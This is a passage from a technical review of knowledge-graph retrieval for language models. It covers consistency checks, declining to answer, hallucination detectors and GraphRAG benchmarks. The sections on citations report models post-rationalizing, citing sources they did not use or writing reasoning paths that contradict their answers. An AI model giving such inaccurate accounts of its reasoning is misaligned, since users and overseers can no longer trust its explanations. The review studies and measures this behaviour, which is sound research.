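Removing the edges nearest the answer lowered the four models' scores by an average of 26.7 points when the supporting graph was small and 7.4 points when it was large, presumably because a large graph contains other routes to the answer. The compact contexts described in the previous section save tokens but contain fewer such routes. The drop was 30.2 points for questions with several answers and 14.4 points for questions with one, so a buyer who asks for all qualified suppliers is more exposed to missing facts than one who asks about a single firm.

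### Checking whether an answer follows

Software can test for some missing facts before a model answers. The derivability check of Jwa and colleagues tests whether an answer can be derived from the supplied facts. On CLUTRR, a set of generated family stories, it uses written rules such as "the father of one's sibling is one's own father". From "Ben is Ana's brother" and "Carl is Ben's father", the rules derive that Carl is Ana's father. Without the fact about Carl, they can't derive an answer, so the check fails and the system can decline to answer.

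Ordinary questions have no such rules, so on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions the check relies on a chain of relations predicted from similar training questions. A case passes if the chain gets enough votes from those questions, the software can follow it to an answer, and the context contains the facts needed to test any extra conditions. The chain may still be wrong. On WebQSP, it matched the question's correct query in 79.3% of the cases that passed.

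For cases where a wrong answer is costly, Jwa and colleagues propose a precision gate. It returns the derived answer, without using a language model, only if the check passes and yields exactly one answer. They fixed the rule in advance and tried it on questions they had set aside:

| Condition for answering | WebQSP answered | Of those, right | Complex answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
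| Check passes | 44.4% | 81.5% | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Check passes with exactly one answer | 17.6% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 95.9% |

The gate leaves more than four fifths of the WebQSP questions and 95% of the complex ones to a model or a person. The precision figures come from small samples (79 right answers out of 88 and 70 out of 73), so the true rates could be several points lower.

The gate also mostly selects questions that a strong model can answer anyway. On the WebQSP test questions that passed, the gate was right 91.3% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 90.6%. But the gate costs almost nothing to run, and a person can trace each of its answers through the graph. It would not help the buyer find the cheapest qualified supplier. Of 410 complex test questions that involved a comparison or a superlative, only 13 passed the derivability check, and all 13 derived answers were wrong.

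### Declining to answer

A model can also judge whether it has enough facts to answer. Jwa and colleagues let seven open models reply that the facts were insufficient, then deleted a necessary fact from each family story. Three of the smaller models still answered about 60% of the questions, and two of the largest answered between 21% and 25%.

To reward answering and declining equally, the researchers used a balanced score:

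balanced score = (accuracy when the facts suffice + share declined when they don't) / 2

Using the derivability check to decide when to decline raised this score from 0.39 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 0.84 for Qwen3 32B. The check relies on the rules used to create the benchmark, and an ordinary business question would not come with such rules.

Models also decline to answer at the wrong times. On ComplexWebQuestions, the open models declined to answer with 20% to 40% of the contexts that contained every correct answer, and answered with 14% to 35% of those that lacked one. A model that declines more often gives users fewer wrong answers, but they may also lose answers that the graph could have provided.

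Whether the facts suffice can depend on unwritten rules. GPT-5 with reasoning called 52.7% of the consistent family contexts insufficient, largely because real families include step-relations that the benchmark rules out. When the researchers added the benchmark's conventions and its 16 rules for combining relations to the prompt, that share fell to 9.8% and correct answers rose from 44.7% to 89.0%. GPT-5 still recognized 98.5% of the contexts with a missing fact. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can benefit from an ontology's rules as well as its facts. The buyer could similarly add a sentence stating whether a missing certificate record means that the supplier has no certificate.

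The wording of the prompt has a large effect too. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) tested questions whose answers were absent from a user's history. A model trained on that history declined to answer 8.7% of them, and 53.3% when the prompt told it to say no if it had nothing relevant. With the same kind of instruction, a version that looked up the history declined 99%. The absent topics were unrelated to the history, so the search returned obviously poor matches. A missing certificate among a supplier's other records would be harder to notice.

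When the graph lacks a fact, a system can look for it elsewhere instead of declining to answer. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) searches the web for missing facts, and it searched more often as the researchers removed more triples. It did better than a system that filled the gaps from the model's own knowledge. Web search could supply a public fact such as the capital of Chile, but probably not the expiry date of a supplier's certificate. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) instead tries to recover missing facts from the rest of the graph, but it still loses accuracy when the graph is incomplete, even with stronger models.

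### Checking whether facts conflict

A context can contain enough facts for an answer and still contradict itself. When one family fact was reversed in CLUTRR, the open models lost between 32% and 42% of their accuracy. The derivability check passed 99.9% of these contexts, because an answer still followed from them.

Jwa and colleagues therefore add a consistency check. Suppose a context contains the true fact that Mia is Sam's sister and the false one that Sam is Mia's parent. The check works as follows:

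1. It sets aside the claim that Sam is Mia's parent.
2. It looks for another path between Sam and Mia among the remaining facts and finds that Mia is Sam's sister.
3. The rules turn "sister" into "sibling", which holds in both directions, so Sam is Mia's sibling.
4. A sibling cannot also be a parent under these rules, so the check flags the context.

The check cannot show which of the two facts is false, because if it started with the sister fact, the parent fact would be the contradictory one. The system therefore reports the conflict and does not answer.

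Where a graph has no rules, the software learns regularities by following random paths through it and counting which relation the graph records between the two ends. It then scores a claimed relation r against another path between the same entities:

score = P(r | path) / (1 − P(no recorded relation | path))

The denominator allows for true relations that nobody recorded. When the relation is "sister" in the path and "father" in the claim, the score is 0.0008, low enough to flag. The software adds a vector-based test and a rule for relations that nearly always have one value, such as place of birth. That rule could catch two birthplaces for one person without needing a second path.

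With written rules, the check found at least 99.8% of the planted contradictions and raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of consistent contexts. The learned version found 83% to 100%. Most open models rarely reported the conflicts themselves, even when the prompt offered "contradictory" as a reply. Three models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, reported 89% to 97% of the reversed family facts, using 540 to 720 output tokens per reply. On PathQuestion they reported only 47% to 60%.

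### What the checks miss

The consistency check needs a second path, which planting a contradiction usually creates but ordinary facts seldom have. In the compact contexts for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, only 2.5% of the facts between named entities had a second path (451 of 17,881). Where one existed, the check also flagged 27.6% of the facts that had not been confirmed to be wrong.

Supplying more facts does not solve this. At least one of SubgraphRAG's 100 facts for a WebQSP question nearly always had a second path, but the learned check flagged only 1.2% of these larger contexts when they contained a reversed fact, no more than when they did not. Large contexts hold many unusual but true combinations, which make a false one harder to pick out.

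The consistency check almost always misses errors that are already in the graph when the software selects its facts. Jwa and colleagues replaced part of a needed fact in the full graph and ran the whole system. The check caught at most about 2% of these substitutions on any benchmark. The system returned an undetected wrong answer for 98% of the affected family questions, 41% of those on PathQuestion and 43% of those on WebQSP.

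Suppose a clerk enters Birch's certificate under Alder's name in the buyer's graph, which then contains `(Alder, holdsValid, C7)` and nothing about Birch's certificate. The software goes through the graph from V20 to C7 to Alder. Both checks pass because the answer follows from the facts and no fact contradicts another. Only evidence from outside the graph, such as the certificate itself, would reveal the error.

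Other graph-based checkers depend on their data in the same way. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that its checker did worse after the researchers deleted 20% of the graph's entities or added 20% false edges.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors let researchers measure cause and effect, because they know exactly which fact they changed. But planted errors provide little evidence of how often errors occur in a real graph or what those errors look like. Unusually, Jwa and colleagues tried their check on errors that were already in Freebase.

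Language models compared the facts in the compact contexts with Wikidata and judged about 1.7% of those it covers to be wrong, or 4.2% when GPT-5 did the labeling. Only two of the 18 confirmed errors had a second path. The check flagged both, along with seven correct facts that had the same score.

The researchers then gave the check more context by surrounding the suspect facts with up to 20 others. It flagged every confirmed error for which it had evidence, but also 99.4% of the correct facts. Its score ranked a wrong fact as more suspicious than a right one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The check's success with planted contradictions did not carry over to this graph, though it may do better on another, because the labels come from models and the confirmed errors are few.

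This is probably because natural errors rarely break a rule as plainly as a record that lists one person as both the sister and the daughter of another. Some errors come from merging two entities with similar names, and others are matters of degree, such as whether a place counts as one of a city's tourist attractions. An outdated price usually breaks no rule, because it looks the same as a current one.

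Tests that corrupt facts at random may also understate the risk to decisions. When Dai and colleagues replaced 10% of the entities, ChatGPT lost only two to three points on the larger datasets, and natural error rates seem to be below 10%. But in a company's records, the facts most likely to be out of date are those that change, such as prices and certificates, and purchases often depend on them. An overall error rate would not show whether errors are concentrated in these facts, so the buyer would learn more by checking a sample of the certificate records against the certificates themselves.

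## Studies of the model's internals and of its stated evidence

Researchers often recommend knowledge graphs because a reader can trace an answer back to its facts. Suppose the buyer's system recommends Birch and cites `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)`. Calling that answer interpretable could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The buyer can inspect the facts the model received. | A saved copy of the prompt |
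| The model cites real facts that support its answer. | A comparison of the citation with the graph and with the question |
| The cited facts caused the answer. | A test that changes a cited fact to see if the answer changes, and a control that changes some other fact |

An explanation is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the records, and faithful if it describes what produced the answer. If a model chose Birch because that name came last in the prompt and then attached a suitable triple, the citation would be traceable but not faithful. Faithfulness in this sense differs from agreement with the supplied text. Canedo's citation check does not measure faithfulness, so the small rise in genuine citations when models listed their evidence first does not show that the evidence produced the answers.

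Some papers claim interpretability without testing whether the reasoning shown produces the answer. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a model write a small graph for each question, correct it with web searches and then answer from it. One question asks which play lies behind the dances that the pianist Dag Achatz transcribed, and the system links Achatz to *Symphonic Dances*, then to *West Side Story*, then to *Romeo and Juliet*. The researchers call such chains interpretable, but they measured accuracy and whether the needed facts appeared, not whether the chain led to the answer. Some of the triples also come from the model's own memory, so they can't be traced to an outside source.

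### Making the model walk the graph

In *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues (2025) link every step of a model's reasoning to a lookup in a knowledge graph. In one version, the model chooses among four actions: find an entity, read one of its properties, list its neighbours along a given relation, or count them. In the other, software picks out the entities in the model's latest step and fetches their relations, and the model selects the relevant ones. Answers were mostly better when the model chose the actions.

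For the buyer, the log of such a walk might show that the model looked up what V20 requires, found C7, then looked up who holds C7 and found Birch. The log is better evidence of what the model received than a citation is, because the software writes the log as the lookups happen. But the log also contains facts that the model did not use, and the model can still answer from memory after a perfect walk. Amayuelas and colleagues scored the final answers and did not test which retrieved facts those answers depended on.

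### Restricting the output to real paths

Other systems prevent the model from writing a path that is not in the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this as follows:

1. The software collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question.
2. It writes each path as a string of tokens and stores the strings in a prefix tree, which shows which tokens can follow any given beginning.
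3. A small model, trained for this task, writes a path. At each token, the software rules out every continuation that is not in the tree.
4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a possible answer.
5. A larger model reads ten such paths with their answers and gives the final answer.

For a path made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the third step multiplies each of the model's usual probabilities by a factor c:

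p(path | question) = ∏ᵢ p(wᵢ | question, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) × c(w₁, …, wᵢ)

The factor is 1 if a stored path begins with those tokens and 0 otherwise. The model could not write that Alder holds a valid C7, because no path in the buyer's graph begins that way.

Luo and colleagues report that 100% of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph, but the method's restriction guarantees this, so the results without it are more informative. Without the restriction, the share of correct answers with a real path fell to 48.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, while the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP, both shares fell.

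On the harder questions, about half of the correct answers came with a path that did not exist. In one example, the unrestricted model wrote that the football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. The stated path cannot have been the reason for that answer. Restricting the path to real facts removes this visible contradiction but does not prove that the model now relies on the path.

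*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies the restriction one triple at a time. The model writes freely until it produces a marker for the start of a triple. It must then complete a triple from the question's subgraph before writing freely again. The model can explain itself between triples, but the graph does not constrain these explanations. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes a similar gap in Luo and colleagues' method, which restricts the paths but not the possible answers or the larger model's final answer.

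### When a real path is the wrong reason

A path can exist in the graph without establishing the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, Luo and colleagues' restricted model followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer was right, but two people can have a child together without being married. The training may encourage such paths, because the small model learned from the shortest paths between the entities in a question and the answer, and these need not express the relation the question asks about.

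The buyer's graph has the same weakness. Suppose the buyer asks which supplier holds the certificate that V20 requires, and the system answers "Birch" with this path:

```
Birch → supplies → V20
```

The path is real and the answer is correct, but an identical path leads from Alder to V20, so it gives no reason to prefer Birch. The path that answers the question goes from V20 to C7 to Birch. If Birch's certificate lapses and someone deletes the triple, that path will disappear, but the path from Birch to V20 will remain and the system may keep naming Birch. A decision can likewise be correct even though the steps that led to it are wrong.

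Liu and colleagues require that a path exist and, separately, that it match the intended question. Cattaneo and colleagues compared retrievers and found that only about a quarter of the triples from GCR, Luo and colleagues' system, were needed, although all its paths are real.

### Attention and alignment inside Llama 2

Researchers can also measure what happens inside a model to find out whether it uses the facts it receives. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on 5,000 one-hop questions about films. Each prompt had about 20 triples, including those on the shortest path from the question to the correct answer, so the model always had the facts it needed.

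Their first measure is how much attention the model pays to that path while it writes its answer. Each layer of the model has several attention heads working in parallel. For each head and answer token, a(path) is the share of attention that goes to the path and a(rest) is the share that goes to the other facts:

attention score = average of [a(path) − a(rest)]

The average covers all layers, heads and answer tokens. The two shares add up to 1, so the score ranges from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues expected a high score to mean that the model was taking a shortcut by answering without considering the surrounding facts.

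The second measure compares the model's internal state with the supplied facts. For each answer token t, hₜ is the vector the model has computed just before its final layer, and gᵢ is the vector that the same model produces for supporting fact i. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

alignment score = average over t of [the largest value of cos(hₜ, gᵢ) over all i]

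Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each score. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was not an exact match and its F1 was below 0.3, so a refusal or a very incomplete list would also count. They repeated the test with two-hop film questions and with questions about tables:

| Attention to path | Alignment with facts | One hop | Two hops | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
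| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

The one-hop results only partly support the idea of a harmful shortcut. More attention to the path went with more hallucination when alignment was high, but with less when alignment was low. Attention was also "low" only in relative terms. Converted back into shares, the average scores mean that the path received about 85% of the counted attention in the low-attention groups and 88% in the high-attention groups.

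Each measure was a weak predictor by itself. The correlation with the hallucination label was −0.05 for attention and 0.15 for alignment. Hallucinated answers had slightly higher attention scores and lower alignment scores, so these signs make sense only if the label marks truthful answers. Based on the squared correlations, attention accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in the label and alignment for about 2%. With 5,000 answers, even such small differences are statistically significant.

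Li and colleagues conclude that alignment is the steadier signal. The group with low attention and high alignment had the lowest rate in all three tests, but attention separated the two-hop answers better. Both high-attention groups had higher rates than both low-attention groups. On tables, the model failed so often that neither measure separated the answers much.

The design of Li and colleagues' alignment measure also makes it hard to interpret. It compares the model's internal state with the supporting facts, which are those around the correct answer. When the model writes a wrong name, its internal state will probably resemble those facts less because they are about something else. Low alignment could therefore result from the error rather than cause it. The vector representing that state also combines the work of the attention heads and the feed-forward layers, which transform each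 token's vector separately, so the measure cannot show that the feed-forward layers are at fault, although the paper suggests they are.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. The differences went in the same direction for the newer Qwen3 8B and 14B and for longer questions, so that direction is not specific to Llama 2. The rates do not apply to current commercial models, which make far fewer mistakes on one-hop questions when given the facts.

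The two measures worked much better together. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both and evaluated it by AUC, the chance that it scores a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Signals used | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| Alignment only | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| Both | 0.833 | 0.851 |
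| Best of six other methods | 0.691 | 0.504 |

The detector caught 52% of Llama 2's hallucinations, and 56% of its warnings were right. For Qwen2.5, it caught 55%, but only 40% of its warnings were right. These results come from one-hop film questions like those it was trained on. A more serious obstacle is that both measures, as the paper defines them, start from the path to the correct answer, which the buyer does not know.

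### Hallucinations in three graph reasoning systems

In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that find their own facts. They collected responses from Readi, which writes a reasoning path and edits it when it conflicts with the graph; Think-on-Graph, which explores a graph step by step; and StructGPT, which alternates between reading data and reasoning. The questions came from GrailQA, WebQSP and QALD-10. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements.

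On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a hallucination. Zhu and colleagues counted any response with at least one factual statement that contradicted, or was not supported by, the retrieved facts or real-world facts. In one example, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The triples listed MarketMakers as a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because "it sounds like a business-focused event". The stated reasoning helps here because it shows that the model judged by the name and overlooked the recorded type.

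The systems may have retrieved the wrong facts or too few, and a long response has more chances to contain a false statement than a short one, so the figure does not show that models misread correct facts 30% of the time. It is also not an error rate for answers. Qwen2.5 7B, the small model whose responses the detector screens, missed the exact answer on about 39% of questions, averaged over the nine combinations of system and question set. A list with one missing name fails exact match even if it contains no false statement.

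Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, uses the retrieved subgraph but does not need the correct answer. It labels each entity and relation with the attention it received from the answer tokens, and adds a score for how closely each relation resembles the question. A graph neural network then combines these values along the edges and estimates the probability of a hallucination. LUCID's average across three performance measures was higher than that of 15 other methods in all nine combinations, but it never beat the next best by more than about 0.02.

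The detector's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Its accuracy averaged 73%, but a detector that never gave a warning would have reached about 70%, the share of responses without a hallucination. AUC is the fairer measure because the threshold is meant to balance missed hallucinations against false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the attention values with random numbers, performance fell sharply, which suggests that attention carries information about errors.

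When LUCID flagged a response from Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers sent the question to the much larger Qwen3 235B. Exact-match scores came within about 1% of those from sending every question to the larger model, at 55% lower cost on average. A company could use LUCID this way without knowing why a response was wrong. But LUCID's probability does not identify the fact that caused an answer, and computing it requires access to the model's attention values.

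### Moving a citation with four words

Changing the input tests a stated reason more directly. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from prior belief and then finds a source that fits. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

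In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control. The model answered a question from five text passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited the summary, although the article was still among the passages.

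The citation moved for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so the training could still have had a smaller effect.

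The control shows that such tests can mislead. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere, but all of the answers did so without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues had no such control and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so their 57% is not comparable with the lower figures.

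A moved citation shows that the model chooses sources partly by matching words, but not that the original citation was false, because the altered passage now contains words that seem to support the answer. Both studies used text passages, so lists of triples would need a separate test. The same names and relations recur throughout such a list, so a model could easily find a plausible citation by matching words.

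### Removing the cited facts

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz ran a test of this kind on a graph of 1,815 entities, which they built for 30 multi-hop questions. They let Mistral Small 4, a model with 119 billion parameters, explore the graph, and left out five questions that it could answer from memory. The model typically visited 10 to 12 entities per question but cited only about two.

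The researchers then altered the graph and started the agent again. Besides the standard agent, they tested one that had to submit its evidence before its answer and one that could cite only entities it had visited. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25:

| Change to the graph | Standard agent | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
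| Same number of other entities removed at random | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Everything except the cited entities removed | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Graph intact, but text of uncited entities hidden | 18 | 15 | 16 |

Removing the cited entities affected the answers far more than removing others, so they depended at least partly on the cited evidence. For the standard agent, removing cited entities changed 76% of the answers, compared with 31% for random removal.

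Terrenzi and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the answers depended on entities the agent visited but did not cite. Removing those entities changed 32% of the standard agent's answers, hardly more than random removal did, and a loss of two correct answers out of 25 could easily be chance. The two restricted agents did badly when only the cited entities were left, but they also had to search again in a nearly empty graph. They recovered most of their accuracy when the graph was intact and only the text of uncited entities was hidden, so they may have needed the uncited entities to reach the evidence rather than as evidence.

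Removing an entity is also a crude test, because the entity may be the answer. If Birch is no longer in the graph, the system will stop recommending it, whatever its reason was. The buyer could instead replace `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` with `(Alder, holdsValid, C7)` in a copy of the graph and repeat the question. If the system still names Birch, the certificate it cited was probably not the reason. If it switches to Alder, the buyer should also try changing an irrelevant fact, and run each version several times, since answers can vary at random. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

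## Benchmarks of graph retrieval against text retrieval

Most of the experiments so far started from an existing graph, but a company usually starts from contracts, emails and price lists. It can search these as text or first pay to turn them into a graph. Benchmarks of whole systems compare these two options.

### Two ways to search the same documents

A standard text retriever cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens and computes an embedding for each, a vector that is close to those of texts with similar meanings. It also embeds the question and puts the closest chunks, often ten, into the prompt. Some systems add a reranker, a model that compares the top chunks with the question and reorders them.

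This works well if one chunk contains the answer. When the buyer asks which supplier holds the certificate that V20 requires, the sentence "Part V20 requires certificate C7" resembles the question. But the letter confirming that Birch holds C7 may not mention V20, so it could rank below dozens of other letters about suppliers. A graph can connect V20 to that letter through C7.

GraphRAG systems for documents usually have a language model extract entities and relations, but they use the resulting graph in different ways. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared a text retriever with several designs:

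- Triple retrieval finds the question's entities in the graph and returns the triples around them, with or without the source text.
- Community GraphRAG, a Microsoft design, groups closely connected entities and has a model summarize each group. Its local search returns entities, relations and detailed summaries, while its global search returns only high-level summaries.
- HippoRAG2 uses the graph to choose chunks, so the model still reads original text.
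- RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries without extracting any relations.

### Errors in extracted graphs

A clerk who enters `(Birch, holdsValid, C7)` in a curated graph has probably seen the certificate. An extraction model works from a passage of text, which it can misread. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which can turn into `(Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity)`. Similarly, "Alder no longer holds a valid C7" could become `(Alder, holdsValid, C7)`, the most harmful triple in the buyer's graph. Because the model processes each passage separately, nothing reconciles contradictory triples.

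Missing facts are at least as serious a problem. In Han and colleagues' tests, the graphs that GPT-4o mini extracted contained only about two thirds of the answer entities. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the retrieved triples included the answer's text for 39% of questions, compared with 89% for ordinary text chunks.

### Scores by type of question

Han and colleagues used the same chunk size, embedding model and answering models for every system. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The first two columns show F1 and the rest show accuracy. The last four columns are from MultiHop-RAG. The documents don't contain answers to its unanswerable questions, so the model should decline to answer them.

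| System | Natural Questions (one hop) | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG, all | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| Triples and text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 34.7 | 17.2 | 97.3 |
| Community, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
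| Community, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

Text retrieval did best on one-hop questions, and HippoRAG2 led by about three points on both multi-hop sets. On MultiHop-RAG, most of the graph systems' advantage came from questions about time.

The last column is the most relevant to hallucination. Local community search and HippoRAG2 combined facts better than text retrieval, but they also led the model to answer more of the questions it should have declined. With global search, the model answered four out of five of these questions. Triples alone led to the most refusals, probably because they gave the model so little information.

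Answers the model has memorized also make these scores a less clear measure of retrieval. On Natural Questions, local community search returned text containing the answer for only 42% of questions, yet Llama 3.1's F1 was 63%, probably because it had learned many of the answers in training.

The graph system's prompts were also longer. On MultiHop-RAG, its local community search supplied an average of 9,770 tokens, compared with 3,631 for text retrieval. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the graph system scored 71.2% and text retrieval 65.8%. Text retrieval rose to 71.0% when Han and colleagues gave it enough extra chunks to match the graph system's token count. They conclude that length does not explain the whole difference. That is fair for temporal questions, where the graph system still led by five points, but its overall lead shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2.

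A better graph, extracted by GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, widened the lead again with the 70B model, raising its score to 75.1%. However, the model correctly declined fewer unanswerable questions (81.1%, down from 88.7%). The better graph did not improve the 8B model's overall score.

The two approaches also succeeded on different questions. With the 8B model, only the graph system was right on 13.6% of MultiHop-RAG questions, and only text retrieval was right on 11.6%. With the 70B model, putting both sets of results in the prompt outperformed the better system by 6.4%, but it also made the prompt longer.

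Summaries are harder to score. Microsoft researchers reported that global search beat text retrieval at summarizing whole collections, with a language model as the judge. Han and colleagues found that such a judge's verdict can depend heavily on the order of the two summaries. In a test on meeting transcripts, GPT-4o called the local graph system's summary more comprehensive 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order. On average across both orders, it judged global search more comprehensive than text retrieval only 3% of the time, though it rated global search slightly more diverse.

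### GraphRAG-Bench

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that existing benchmarks test little beyond finding scattered facts. Their own, GraphRAG-Bench, has 4,076 questions about old, lesser-known novels and cancer-treatment guidelines. There are four levels: finding a fact, reasoning across passages, summarizing, and creative tasks such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The accuracy score gives three quarters of its weight to factual agreement with a reference answer and one quarter to similarity of meaning:

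| Text and system | Fact | Reasoning | Summary | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: text retrieval with reranker | 60.9 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 38.3 |
| Novels: HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| Novels: Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| Novels: LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 23.8 |
| Guidelines: text retrieval with reranker | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| Guidelines: HippoRAG2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
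| Guidelines: Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| Guidelines: LightRAG | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

HippoRAG2 did about as well as text retrieval at finding facts and clearly better at reasoning about novels. Its lead in reasoning was much smaller on the guidelines, which are closer to a company's documents. The differences among graph systems were often larger than the difference between the best one and text retrieval. Xiang and colleagues tested eleven graph frameworks against one text retriever, with and without reranking, so picking the best graph score for each task favors graphs.

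In creative tasks on the guidelines, the retrieved material supported 37% of claims with text retrieval, 59% with HippoRAG2 and 79% with LightRAG. Graph retrieval may reduce unsupported claims in long answers, although a larger context can also support more claims because it contains more information. HippoRAG2's summaries of the guidelines covered only 46% of the expected evidence, compared with 79% for text retrieval.

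The way the questions were made favors graphs. GPT-4.1 first turned the texts into structured relations, and the reasoning questions had to draw on at least three triples. As in Dai and colleagues' first experiment, the questions are about facts already expressed as triples.

Xiang and colleagues also conclude that text retrieval gets worse as a collection grows. They report that reasoning accuracy on novels fell from 58.6% with the smallest collection to 43.2% with the largest. But all four scores for the smallest collection exactly match the text retriever's scores on the medical guidelines, so they probably come from the wrong dataset. Between the medium and large collections, reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 41.3% to 43.2%.

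### More evidence, less relevance

Zhuang and colleagues used the medical part of GraphRAG-Bench to study why graph systems often do worse than expected. Graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG, the predecessor of HippoRAG2, retrieved more of the needed evidence than plain text retrieval did. But their context relevance, roughly the share of retrieved material that bears on the question, was 36.86% to 54.61%, against 62.87% for text retrieval. The gain in evidence came almost entirely from creative tasks, where LightRAG found 81% of the needed evidence and text retrieval found 45%. On reasoning questions, LightRAG found slightly less than text retrieval. Three of the researchers also worked on GraphRAG-Bench, so this study is not an independent check of the benchmark.

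Xiang and colleagues' results for reasoning about novels also suggest that relevance matters:

| System | Evidence found | Context relevance | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval with reranker | 64.5% | 82.1% | 42.9% |
| HippoRAG | 87.9% | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| HippoRAG2 | 69.8% | 85.8% | 53.4% |

HippoRAG retrieved the most evidence but led to the worst answers. Canedo, by contrast, found that distractors hardly mattered, but his models were stronger and his prompts always contained the whole answer path.

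Zhuang and colleagues blame faulty relations for the irrelevant material, so their system, LinearRAG, does not extract any. A small program finds the names in each sentence and links every entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. For each question, the system gives the entities it names a starting score and spreads these scores through shared sentences:

new a(e) = max[a(e), Σₛ q(s) × Σ_f a(f)]

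Here a(e) is the score of entity e, s runs over the sentences that mention e, q(s) is the similarity of sentence s to the question, and f runs over all entities in s. Suppose V20 starts with a score of 1 and "Part V20 requires certificate C7" has a similarity of 0.8. C7's score is then at least 0.8, and in the next round part of that score passes to Birch through "Birch holds a valid C7". Finally, the system ranks passages by their links to high-scoring entities and their similarity to the question, and the model reads the top five.

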